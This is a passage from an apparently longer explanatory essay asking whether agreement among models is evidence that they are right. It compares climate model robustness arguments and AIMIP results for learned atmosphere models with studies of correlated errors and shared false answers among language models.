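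The assumptions that vary between models are supported by different evidence in each model. One model may depend on measurements of moisture and droplet size in clouds, and another on measurements of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Two contradictory cloud schemes can both have supporting data, because there are too few observations to decide between them. Lloyd (2010), in *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models*, gives the example of water vapour. Satellites and instruments on land and at sea confirmed that the amounts in the models were in the right range. That evidence does not depend on comparing the models' temperatures with the temperature record.

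Lloyd answers the objection that modellers adjust their models to fit the known temperature record by turning to a quantity they do not use when building the models, the height of the boundary between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere. In 2003, Ben Santer and colleagues simulated changes in this height. Their results matched the observations when they included human influences, but not with natural influences alone. Lloyd also points out that adjusting a model to fit many quantities at once is hard, since a change that improves the fit to one can worsen the fit to another.

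A single model with all this evidence would already have considerable support. Lloyd treats each additional model as a further experiment on the core. If the core reproduced the observed warming only with one cloud scheme, that scheme might explain the match. The core reproduces the warming with many different schemes, so this explanation is less likely. Schupbach describes this kind of reasoning.

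Philosophers disagree about whether comparing models itself confirms anything. For Weisberg, the comparison identifies what follows from the models' common structure, but the confirmation comes from earlier evidence that this kind of mathematics can represent what is being modeled. *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* remarks that Lloyd's later account focuses on the evidence for the models' individual assumptions. This dispute matters little for deciding whether to believe the models. Lloyd herself stresses that her conclusion depends heavily on how well each model fits the data, so on either view agreement would be worth little without other kinds of evidence.

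### What the laws contribute

Scientists and engineers in other fields constantly use the laws that climate models are based on. Weisberg mentions that Newtonian mechanics has guided spacecraft to other planets. A climate scientist therefore has strong reason to believe the laws before running any climate model.

A simple calculation shows how much this outside evidence can matter. Suppose several models share a component. If the component is sound, each model gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. If it is unsound, they all give the same answer, which is as likely to be wrong as right. The table gives the likelihood ratio in favour of a claim when every model's answer is yes.

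| Probability that the shared component is sound | Ratio for one model | Ratio for five models |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 6.1 | 12 |
| 99% | 8.6 | 118 |

When the shared component is as likely to be unsound as sound, consulting four more models adds no evidence. When it is almost certainly sound, agreement among five models is about 14 times as strong as evidence as one model's answer. The models share the same amount in both cases, and only the quality of the evidence for what they share differs. Nobody has numbers like these for real climate models, whose other errors are not independent either, so the table can show only the direction of the effect.

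The laws also explain why correct models should agree. Extra carbon dioxide slows the escape of heat to space, so the Earth takes in more energy than it loses until it has warmed enough to restore the balance. Any model that represents this process correctly should show warming, whatever its cloud scheme, unless something else in the model cancels the effect. Scientists can work this out in advance, so they can explain the agreement without appealing to imitation or coincidence.

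In a test of independence, a shared assumption is a possible source of shared error, as any assumption common to all of Perrin's measurements of Avogadro's number would have been. Lloyd's argument, by contrast, requires the models to share the greenhouse core, because the success of a model with a different core would be no evidence for the greenhouse one. She even expects the models to represent that core more similarly as they improve. Reto Knutti and other climate scientists allowed for both kinds of reasoning in advice they wrote for the IPCC in 2010. They said that confidence in a result may increase if the models represent the relevant processes in truly different ways, and also if scientists understand well the processes that determine the result.

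The main reason the laws help with projections is that physicists expect them to hold in climates nobody has observed. Carbon dioxide will still absorb heat radiation when there is twice as much of it in the air, and energy will still be conserved. Patterns in past weather records may not hold in a new climate. If dry springs have usually led to hot summers in some region, for example, that relationship might change once the region is warmer. This is a concern for climate models that learn from data.

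Climate models have also had some success outside recent conditions. Lloyd reports that they can reproduce features of the climate of 6,000 years ago, when some regions were unusually warm, and of 21,000 years ago, at the height of the last ice age. But the air contained less carbon dioxide in both periods than it does now, so the case for trusting the models in a world with much more of it still depends partly on the physical laws.

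### One election and the next

Parker found that agreement among climate models gives little support to their predictions, while Lloyd thinks it can help to confirm the models. In *Robustness of Climate Models*, Stuart Gluck (2023) argues that Parker and Lloyd are answering different questions and illustrates this with the example of an election.

Suppose several models all predict that candidate A will beat candidate B. If every model relies on the state of the economy, and they differ only slightly in how much weight they give to growth in the last quarter, their agreement is no surprise. Consulting them all is in effect consulting one model several times. Suppose instead that one model relies on the economy, another on the candidates' popularity, another on their policies and another on cultural factors. Agreement among these models is better evidence that A will win, because A has the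 advantage whichever factor decides the election.

The mixed collection is a worse choice for someone who wants to use the models again at the next election, because its models give conflicting accounts of why people vote as they do, and those accounts may lead to different predictions next time. This person would do better with models whose account of voting has evidence behind it and which drop any factor that turns out not to matter. As researchers make these changes, the models become more alike, so their agreement about a single election is weaker evidence that they are right. Their predictions may still become more trustworthy, because the models are more likely to be right for the right reasons.

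Parker's question resembles the one about a single election, and Lloyd's resembles the one about using the models again. Gluck accepts that when climate models share much of their code, their agreement alone should not convince anyone that the world will be more than 2°C warmer in the 2090s than in the 1890s. He still thinks people should be more confident in this projection, because there is good evidence for the type of model that produced it. This reasoning is safer for the climate than for elections, since voters may care about different things next time, whereas carbon dioxide will keep absorbing heat as before.

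### The limits of the shared core

Physical laws determine only part of what a climate model does. Lloyd acknowledges that no general theory of climate lets scientists calculate the effect of every factor on temperature, rain and wind. Each model combines laws from several branches of physics, usually in a combination that nobody has tested before. It also needs parameterizations, which are formulas but not laws, and the simulation would break down without the ones for clouds. These formulas rest partly on measurements of clouds in the present climate, so one that works well today could be wrong in a world 4°C warmer, even though energy is conserved in both climates.

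Simplifications that all the models share can also cause errors in all of them, as happened with the two ecological models of population growth. Lloyd accepts that climate models may agree because the people who build them share conventions and practices. A good match with past temperatures does not rule this out. She quotes the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl, who wrote that scientists find the models' success with twentieth-century warming reassuring, but went on to criticise that inference. A model that exaggerates the warming from greenhouse gases can still match the record if it also exaggerates the cooling from particle pollution. The two errors would no longer cancel if the air became cleaner while greenhouse gases kept building up.

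Lloyd's argument is also about the causes of warming that has already happened. Lloyd uses measles to show how explaining differs from predicting. Exposure to the virus explains every case, but it predicts illness poorly when few of those exposed fall ill, as in a mostly vaccinated population. Similarly, scientists can know that greenhouse gases helped to warm the planet without knowing how much rain Spain will get in the 2080s. Parker likewise treats the cause of recent warming and the future climate as separate questions.

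The more directly a projection follows from the laws, the more they support it. They fairly directly imply that the planet will keep warming if greenhouse gases keep increasing. The amount of warming depends heavily on clouds, and Lloyd notes that the uncertainties multiply when scientists use the models for particular regions. People who cite climate models to defend their trust in AI systems that agree are often asking about something specific that nobody has checked. Their question is more like one about regional rainfall in the 2080s than one about the cause of past warming, and the shared laws give much less reason to trust agreement among climate models on questions of that kind. Lloyd's example is much more favourable, because thermometers had already recorded the warming that the models reproduced.

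## Learned and physics-based models of the same atmosphere

Lloyd's argument relies on the physical laws that climate models share. Most learned climate models do not solve the governing equations, so researchers can use them to test how much those laws contribute.

### The AI Model Intercomparison Project

The closest thing to such a test is the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP). *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules and first results. The project gives learned models a task that climate scientists first set for physics-based models in 1989. Instead of simulating the ocean, modellers supply the observed sea temperatures and sea ice for each month from late 1978 to the end of 2024, and each model simulates the atmosphere above.

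Under the project's rules, developers train their models only on the years 1979 to 2014 of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based weather model. The years 2015 to 2024 are kept for testing. The project also asks for runs in which the whole sea surface is 2°C or 4°C warmer than it was. Nothing in the training data resembles these conditions, and no observations exist to check the runs against. In physics-based models, however, the land warms more than the sea, which is a well-understood result.

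Six groups submitted eight models with very different designs. ACE2.1-ERA5, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a neural network to move the whole atmosphere forward six hours at a time. MD-1.5, from the University of Maryland, moves it forward a month at a time. NVIDIA's cBottle generates separate snapshots of weather to match the sea temperatures it is given, without stepping through time. Google's NeuralGCM, submitted in two versions, is a hybrid that solves the equations of motion for large-scale winds and uses a neural network in place of the parameterizations.

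The rules forbid developers from using carbon dioxide concentration as a model input. The concentration rose steadily throughout the training years, so a network can infer the date from it and learn, for example, to associate a particular concentration with a particular El Niño.

AIMIP still does not isolate what the physical equations add. Unlike the physics-based models, the learned models were all trained on a single record, ERA5. A physics-based model helped to produce ERA5, so some physics reaches the learned models indirectly. Most of the physics-based runs used for comparison also include rising carbon dioxide, which the learned runs omit. Any of these factors could account for a difference between the two ensembles.

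### Close agreement by the month, wide disagreement by the decade

Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, compared five of the learned models with five physics-based ones. They first subtracted each model's own long-term average at every location, so a model that was always 1°C too warm would not count as disagreeing with the others. For each month from 1979 to 2014, they calculated the variance between the models in near-surface temperature over land. It averaged 0.73 K² for the learned ensemble and 2.18 K² for the physics-based one, which correspond to typical differences from the ensemble average of about 0.85°C and 1.5°C. Someone who judged the ensembles only by their agreement would prefer the learned one.

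*Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in long-term warming. According to ERA5, the land warmed by 0.96°C between 1981 and 2014. The physics-based runs gave between 0.63 and 1.06°C, and the learned ones between −0.28 and 1.18°C, leaving out the most extreme 5 percent at each end. MD-1.5 cooled slightly, and ACE2.1-ERA5 hardly warmed at all. For the temperature and humidity trends the study examined, the learned ensemble's range was two to six times as wide as the physics-based ensemble's.

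Most of this apparent conflict comes from the difference between a monthly temperature and a trend. Monthly temperatures on land vary far more with the seasons than they have risen over recent decades. Suppose the height of the summer peak above the yearly average varies between models with a standard deviation of 1°C. If the seasonal cycle is a sine wave, this adds 1²/2, or 0.5 K², to the average monthly variance. Suppose also that the total warming over the period varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. Once each model's average is subtracted, the trend lines cross in the middle of the period and are furthest apart at its ends. This adds only 0.5²/12, or about 0.02 K², so a serious disagreement about climate change would barely affect the monthly figure.

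Landsberg and colleagues suggest that the learned models agree so closely each month because they all learned the seasonal cycle from ERA5. Averaging over twelve months, which removes the seasonal cycle, narrowed the gap between the two ensembles, although the physics-based models still disagreed more with one another.

The studies also used different sets of models. Landsberg and colleagues left MD-1.5 and cBottle out of their main comparison because both vary unrealistically little from run to run, while Baxter and colleagues included them. This difference explains part of the contrast, but even without MD-1.5, the learned models' trends range from 0.26 to 1.24°C, a spread more than twice as wide as that of the physics-based models.

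The training record contains 36 summers and 36 winters but only one episode of long-term warming. Most of the models also learned by predicting the weather hours or days ahead, where a slow trend hardly affects the score. So it is unsurprising that they agree about the seasons and disagree about the trend. Their close monthly agreement is of little use for predicting future warming.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

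Several learned models matched the observed warming of the land. This is weaker evidence than a similar match by a physics-based model, because the learned models were trained on data that included the warming. Baxter and colleagues therefore checked whether the models reproduced observed changes for reasons that make physical sense.

The stratosphere has cooled over recent decades, and physics-based models attribute this mainly to carbon dioxide and the loss of ozone. Most of the AIMIP models also cooled the stratosphere, although they received neither as an input. This is probably because the seas warmed during the same years, so the networks learned to associate warm seas with a cold stratosphere. That association works for the past but could fail if carbon dioxide stopped rising while the seas kept warming.

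A related experiment used ACE2-ERA5, an earlier version of the Allen Institute's model that does take carbon dioxide as an input. With observed carbon dioxide and sea temperatures, the simulated land warmed. When the researchers held carbon dioxide fixed but kept the observed sea warming, the land warming disappeared, so it depended on the carbon dioxide input. In physics-based models, warmer seas alone produce most of the warming on land. With greenhouse gases and other outside influences held at preindustrial levels, land in these models still warmed by 0.60°C on average, compared with 0.90°C when those influences changed as observed.

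Simple algebra shows why the record could not correct this mistake. Let *T* be the warming of the land, *S* the warming of the sea and *C* the rise in carbon dioxide, and suppose that *T* = *aS* + *bC*. If carbon dioxide always rises in proportion to sea temperature, then *C* = *kS* for some constant *k*, so *T* = (*a* + *bk*)*S*. The record determines the sum *a* + *bk* but not *a* or *b* separately. A model that attributes all the land warming to the sea therefore fits the past exactly as well as one that attributes it all to carbon dioxide. Their predictions would differ only if sea temperature and carbon dioxide stopped rising in proportion.

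Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, dealt with this problem by generating new data. They worked with learned models that imitate SHiELD, a physics-based model from a US government laboratory. One trained only on simulations of recent decades predicted that the land would cool if the seas were 4°C warmer. The researchers then used SHiELD to run nine five-year simulations. In these, sea temperatures rose by 1°C a year, and every 30 days carbon dioxide jumped to a random level between a quarter and four times its central value. A new network trained on a mixture that included these simulations predicted the effect of seas 4°C warmer with a typical error of 0.22°C relative to SHiELD. The same network did much worse when trained without these runs. Forcing it to conserve energy made no consistent difference.

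This complicates the claim that models need governing equations to be trustworthy outside known conditions. The successful network does not solve the equations, but it had to learn from examples in which the sea and the gas varied separately. No weather record contains enough of these. SHiELD could supply them because its equations can be solved for conditions that have never occurred.

A network that learns from a physics-based model also learns its mistakes. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (Zhang, 2026) found that the physics-based model SHiELD produces between 1.2 and 3.2 times as many hot days on land as the ERA5 reanalysis, depending on the threshold for a hot day. A network trained on SHiELD had the same excess, while one of the same design trained on ERA5 mostly had the right number. Two networks trained on SHiELD would therefore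 agree with each other but both produce too many hot days.

cBottle was most plainly right for the wrong reason about the winds high above the equator, which switch between easterly and westerly roughly every fourteen months. The timing of its reversals had a correlation of 0.98 with the record from 1980 to 2014, but −0.1 from 2015, after its training data ended. Sea temperatures do not drive the reversals, which arise within the atmosphere, and cBottle cannot carry a cycle forward because it generates each snapshot separately. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it had in effect memorised which winds went with which pattern of sea temperatures, something nobody could have detected from the training years alone.

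### Where the learned models did better

The physics-based models had larger errors in the average climate. In the comparison by Landsberg and colleagues, one of the five was 2.8°C too warm on average from 1979 to 2014, and the others were between 0.9°C too cold and 0.3°C too warm. None of the learned models was wrong by more than 0.5°C. These errors do not appear in the monthly variance, because the calculation removes each model's average first.

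The physics-based ensemble was also overdispersed, meaning its pooled results covered a wider range than the real weather. The learned ensemble had the opposite fault to a lesser degree. Its extremes were too mild, and over land the threshold for its hottest 1 percent of months was more than 1°C lower than in the physics-based ensemble. On this evidence, the learned models represented the recent climate better, but they had trained on ERA5 for the same years, an advantage the physics-based models lacked.

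The physics-based models overstated the warming high in the tropical atmosphere since 1981 by almost a factor of two. Their results agreed fairly closely, and the ERA5 figure lay outside their range. Researchers have linked this shared error to the way models represent convection, the rising of warm, moist air, which depends on parameterizations, formulas that serve the same purpose in every model. The models' well-supported causal core, the physical laws they share, did not prevent a fault in these formulas.

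Before AIMIP, *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) had found that ACE2-ERA5 and NeuralGCM reproduced this tropical warming better than physics-based models did. Outside the tropics, ACE2-ERA5 best matched how warming varied with height. This surprised the researchers, since NeuralGCM solves the equations of motion and ACE2-ERA5 does not. The result is less impressive in light of the later experiment, in which ACE2-ERA5 produced almost no warming at any height in the tropics when its carbon dioxide input was held fixed.

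The hybrid model NeuralGCM behaved most like the physics-based models when the seas warmed. In AIMIP, NeuralGCM and the physics-based models all followed ERA5's land warming closely. *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models* (Zhang and Merlis, 2025) had already compared NeuralGCM, ACE2-ERA5 and cBottle with a physics-based model, using seas 2°C warmer than normal. The land warmed more than the sea in NeuralGCM, as physics requires. Some land areas warmed and others cooled in ACE2-ERA5, and the land warmed too little in cBottle.

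Zhang and Merlis think the equations inside NeuralGCM may explain its success, but they add that its training differed too. NeuralGCM also erred by strongly cooling the stratosphere when only the seas had changed, which the physics-based model did not do.

Some results appeared even in models without physical equations. All the models in that comparison predicted more rain worldwide when the seas were warmer, by about as much as the physics-based model did. Zhang and Merlis suggest that the networks could learn this from today's weather, because warm air already holds more moisture than cold air and moist air brings heavier rain. A relationship learned across the range of present conditions may carry over to a warmer climate, even if nobody has written it into the model.

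DLESyM, a fully learned model from the University of Washington and NVIDIA, also warmed the land plausibly in AIMIP. However, its map of sea temperatures also covers the land, using values filled in from the seas on either side. The researchers warmed these values along with the sea, so the model may simply have passed that warming on to the land.

### Errors that disagreement revealed and errors it did not

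With seas 2°C warmer, the variance between the learned models in the study by Landsberg and colleagues rose from 0.73 to 1.42 K², and several models gave responses that make no physical sense. Across AIMIP as a whole, Henn and colleagues report that ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle and MD-1.5 all simulated cooling over parts of the land in the warmer-sea experiments. Someone who knew nothing about the physics could have seen from the growing disagreement that the models were no longer reliable.

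The warning was weaker than the doubling suggests. The estimate of 1.42 has a range of 0.78 to 1.70, which includes the results of leaving out each model in turn. At the bottom of that range the variance is barely above normal, so much of the increase may have come from one model. Even 1.42 is less than the 2.18 that the physics-based models showed under ordinary conditions, so only someone who knows how much the learned models usually disagree would notice the increase.

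The test years show that models can all err in the same direction. Landsberg and colleagues list average errors for seven learned models. For 1979 to 2014, five were slightly too warm and two were too cold. For 2015 to 2024, all seven were too cold, by an average of 0.45°C. The last decade was warmer than the years the models had trained on, and they did not fully reproduce the warming. Their average errors spread out somewhat, but comparing the models with one another could not have shown that the real temperature was higher than all of them simulated.

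Learned and physics-based models can also share an error. The high-altitude summer winds over the North Atlantic and Europe have changed in a wave-like pattern since 1981. On an index of the pattern's strength, the change in ERA5 is 3.70 metres per second. The learned runs mostly fell between −0.91 and 2.22, and the physics-based runs between −0.96 and 1.81. Every run was below the observed value, even though the learned models were trained on the real winds. Without the observed value for comparison, the agreement of two such different kinds of model that the change was less than 3 metres per second would look like strong confirmation of a false claim.

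Missing processes cause similar trouble. Rain soaks into the soil and evaporates over the following weeks, which cools the air, so a dry spell can make later heat worse. Zhang measured this delayed effect by correlating evaporation on summer days with rainfall two to four weeks earlier. Three versions of the Allen Institute's model reproduced only 17 to 23 percent of the correlation in the data they had learned from, and NeuralGCM reproduced 19 percent. None of the four keeps track of soil moisture. NeuralGCM's equations describe the movement of air and could not make up for this omission. If all four models agreed that a drought would not lead to a severe heatwave, their agreement would be very weak evidence.

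### What carries over to language models

The AIMIP results support the view that models trained on records can agree closely on patterns that recur in those records, and that this agreement is weak evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Language models also learn from records of the past, so their agreement on common questions may be less informative about unusual ones. But nobody can use the climate figures, such as the variance in monthly temperatures, to calculate how often language models will be wrong together.

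The failure of cBottle after 2014 has a direct counterpart in language models. A model may answer a test question correctly because the answer was in its training text, and several models may do so for the same reason. Their success shows that they have retained the answer, but it is poor evidence that they could have worked it out. Questions whose answers became known only after training ended are a better test, as the years after 2014 were for the learned climate models.

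The problem of causes that always rise together applies less to language models. ERA5 records past weather, and nobody could change the sea temperature for half of the planet to see what happened. The text that language models learn from includes reports of experiments in which researchers varied one cause at a time, and textbooks that state physical laws and explain how to use them. A language model can write down the law of conservation of energy and apply it to a new problem, so the lack of governing equations in its design is less of a handicap than it was for ACE2-ERA5. The user still cannot tell from a short answer whether the model reasoned from a law or repeated a common statement.

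Climate researchers also knew from physics-based models that land should warm more than the sea, so they could recognise a cooling continent in a learned model's output as a mistake. They could hold carbon dioxide fixed and see which results disappeared. A user can reword a question to an AI system and see whether the answer changes, but for many questions, such as whether Norway withdrew a medicine in the 1970s, no physical law or other separate theory predicts how it should change.

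## What language models share instead of governing equations

Physicists can test the laws that climate models share without running a climate model. Laboratory experiments show, for example, that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation. Language models share training text, training methods and the objective of predicting the next token, none of which is a tested theory of the subject a user asks about. If the subject is withdrawn medicines, no experiment shows that what people have written about them is generally true.

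Extra models add little evidence when the material they share may be unsound. Language models share training text, and its reliability varies from question to question. Text about the boiling point of water is based on many measurements, so answers learned from it have that support too, but everything written about one country's drug regulation fifty years ago may come from a single article. A user who sees three matching answers usually can't tell whether they are based on many sources or one.

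### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both got it wrong. It used two public collections of answers. Stanford's HELM collection covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and one run by the AI platform Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. On HELM, the average across pairs of models was 60 percent, while random choice among each question's three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 percent, against 13 percent for random choice.

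Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, having the same developer was associated with a match rate about 2 percentage points higher, and an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with a rate more than 5 points higher. But random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people who don't know the answer would also tend to pick those.

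The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it also matters how often that happens. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4 percent of the questions, and they choose the same wrong option on a third of those. When they agree, they are right 98 percent of the time. If they choose the same wrong option on 60 percent of the questions both get wrong, their accuracy when they agree falls only to 96 percent. If they also tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong on 12 percent of them, it falls to 91 percent.

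This can make a vote among models less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, without internet access. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a vote that took the most common answer among the 15 scored 0.843. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

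The researchers conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail on the same questions. Voting would still have helped someone who did not know which model was best, since the average model scored only 0.75 and the vote beat 11 of the 15. If the 15 models had been independent with the same average accuracy, the majority would have been correct on about 98 percent of the questions, so shared errors eliminated more than half of the possible gain from voting.

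At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group in a sense knows the answers. But if 15 models each picked one of four options at random, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7 percent, of the questions.

Unanimity was a good sign on this test. All 15 models were right on 95 questions, and all 15 were wrong on five. Even if they chose the same wrong option on all five, 95 of the 100 unanimous answers were correct. Agreement alone, however, would not have distinguished these five from the other 95. One of the five concerned an official resolution whose text the models did not have. On another, about the composition of Congress, the correct option was "none".

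Averaging numerical estimates has the same problem. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million rough estimates of quantities from 15 fairly small models. Combining thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent. If the answers' errors had been independent and centred on the true value, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent.

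A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that *N* correlated answers are worth, where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two:

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

The correlation ρ was 0.906 for answers from the same model, so thirty answers were equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. When the answers came from different models, ρ fell to 0.591, and thirty were equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

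The models tended to err on the same questions in the same direction. All of them overestimated very small quantities and underestimated very large ones, but this explained only a small part of the shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not identify what caused the rest. Similar training text, odd features of the questions or mistakes in the answer key would each produce this pattern. The two researchers found likely mistakes in 5.5 percent of the key, too few to explain much of the shared error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found correlated errors in forecasts, suggests overlapping training text, similar feedback training and similar network design as possible causes.

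Many of the models in these studies are now well behind the best. In an exploratory check, Ding included three newer models from Anthropic and found that confident errors by models from different companies still coincided more often than their separate error rates would predict.

Agreement among models is more useful when they tend to make different errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that on reasoning problems, taking the answer most models give can work better than using a process reward model, a network trained to score the steps of a solution. According to its analysis, the decisive condition is a low correlation between the models' errors. A mathematics problem may have one right answer and many wrong ones, so two models that make independent errors seldom reach the same wrong number. But a yes-or-no question, such as whether Norway withdrew a medicine, has only one wrong answer,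 so two models that both get it wrong always agree.

### Two models that accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study yes-or-no cases of this kind. False agreement occurs when two models both accept the same false claim. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be their error correlation, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Then

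false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is how often both models would accept a false claim if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two models.

Suppose one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and a second accepts 5 percent. If their errors are independent, they both accept 0.5 percent of false claims. If the first model also makes every mistake the second makes, they both accept 5 percent. Someone who knows only the two error rates cannot tell which case holds, although false agreement is ten times as common in the latter. The rate of false agreement is the denominator of the likelihood ratio when both models accept a claim, so their agreement could be ten times weaker as evidence for it.

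People often try to reduce shared error by pairing models from different families, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that use the numbers inside a model as it processes a claim to label the claim true or false. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

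Two families had only one model each, and both were less accurate than average. These models could appear only in mixed pairs, which made mixed pairs look worse. The table leaves out these two models and uses the first type of probe.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| False agreement expected from independent errors | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Extra false agreement from correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
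| Total false agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Correlation accounts for only about half of the rate at which two models accept the same false claim, so lowering it by a fifth reduces that rate by about one percentage point. A less accurate second model can easily cancel that gain. Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both then accept the same false claim 9.8 percent of the time. Replacing one of them with an equally accurate model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the shared error rate to 8.2 percent. If the replacement accepts 26 percent of false claims and the correlation is still 0.26, the shared error rate is back at 9.8 percent.

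Using probes to read the numbers inside the models did not make their errors more independent either. Gorbett and colleagues compared the probes with the models' own yes-or-no answers, adjusted so that both accepted the same number of claims. False agreement was 13.3 percent for the answers and 9.1 percent for the probes. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were no less correlated (0.28) than those of the answers (0.25).

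The researchers also devised a check that finds some shared errors without anyone knowing the right answers. It pairs each claim with its complement, such as "61 is less than 72" with "61 is greater than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both must have accepted the same false claim.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, and the check catches these. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent. Analyzing the answers alone could not expose these errors, because the answers would look the same if the false claims they accepted had been true.

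The check therefore gives only a minimum for the amount of false agreement, and a low result does not mean that false agreement is rare. On three of the data sets, typically between 8 and 37 percent of what two models both accepted was false, but the check could certify only 2 to 11 percent. It works worst for models that seldom contradict themselves. A user could ask three systems whether Norway withdrew the medicine and then, in a new conversation, whether the medicine stayed on sale. This would expose a system that tends to say yes to everything, but it would not detect a mistake that all three had learned from the same article.

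### How much agreement to expect

Models can get the same questions wrong without having learned the same mistake, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each correctly answer 95 percent of easy yes-or-no questions and 55 percent of hard ones, on a test with equal numbers of both. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each group. Each model is right 75 percent of the time overall, so someone who knew only that figure and assumed independent errors would expect both to be wrong on 6.25 percent of the questions. Both are actually wrong on 10.25 percent, and their errors have a correlation of 0.21.

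Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that earlier studies compared agreement with a baseline that leaves this out. One of those studies was by Kim and colleagues, including Garg. Jo and colleagues reanalysed its two collections of multiple-choice answers using item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a test-taker's ability from a question's difficulty. It sets the probability of a correct response to Φ(*a*θ + *d*), where θ is the model's ability, *d* is higher for easier questions, *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Each answer option had its own values, so the baseline also allowed for tempting wrong answers.

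Excess agreement is the correlation that remains after subtracting what a baseline predicts. Much of it disappeared once the baseline accounted for question difficulty, and some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative. One interpretation is that models often agree on wrong answers because the questions are hard or misleading for all of them.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement. In the extreme case, the baseline assigns each question a type that specifies exactly which models will get it right. Once the type is known, no correlation between the models remains, but only because the baseline redescribes the data.

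Even their simpler baseline has a similar problem, because it estimates how hard a question is from the models' own answers. If every model had learned the same false claim from one web page, the analysis would classify the question as hard and no longer count the shared mistake as excess agreement. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement fell to the level of noise, although those models probably share much of their design and training. It grew again as they added models from other companies.

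The researchers therefore leave open whether the HELM models are unusually alike. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters, which corresponded more closely to who had developed the models than to any subject specialisation. The researchers conclude that some of the agreement among these models comes from shared origins.

For a user who can't judge how hard a question is, the strength of the evidence doesn't depend on what caused the overlap. In the example with easy and hard questions, two matching answers have a likelihood ratio of 0.6025/0.1025, or about 5.9, whereas independent errors at the same overall accuracy would give 9. A shared source that caused the same overlap would lower the ratio just as much. A user who can recognise a hard question can weigh agreement more accurately, because the ratio is 361 for an easy question and only 1.5 for a hard one.

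Jo and colleagues recommend using theory to choose the baseline, by deciding beforehand which causes of agreement to treat as expected. Climate scientists can do this with the governing equations, because the physics explains why the models should agree that carbon dioxide causes warming. The equations describe the atmosphere and also make up much of each model's code, so a theory of the atmosphere is also a theory of how the models will behave.

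For language models, the theory of the subject is separate from the theory of how models make errors. Arithmetic determines the sum of two numbers, and therefore what every correct model will answer. How often two models that get the sum wrong will give the same wrong number depends on what they learned in training and how they calculate. To work out how much false agreement to expect, researchers would need a theory of how training produces errors. Where a theory of the subject is as complete as arithmetic, the user can calculate the answer and has little need to compare models.

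Someone who knows the subject can still sometimes tell that models agree more than they should. One of the Colombian questions that all 15 models got wrong was about when criminal law begins to protect a life, a contested point in legal doctrine. If models give the same answer where experts disagree, they have probably all learned one side of the dispute.

### Convergence of internal representations

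One thing language models might share in place of physical laws is a way of organising what they have learned. A neural network turns each sentence or picture into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and similar inputs tend to get similar lists. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They reported signs of this even between language models and image models. If they are right, large models may agree because they have all learned the structure of the same world.

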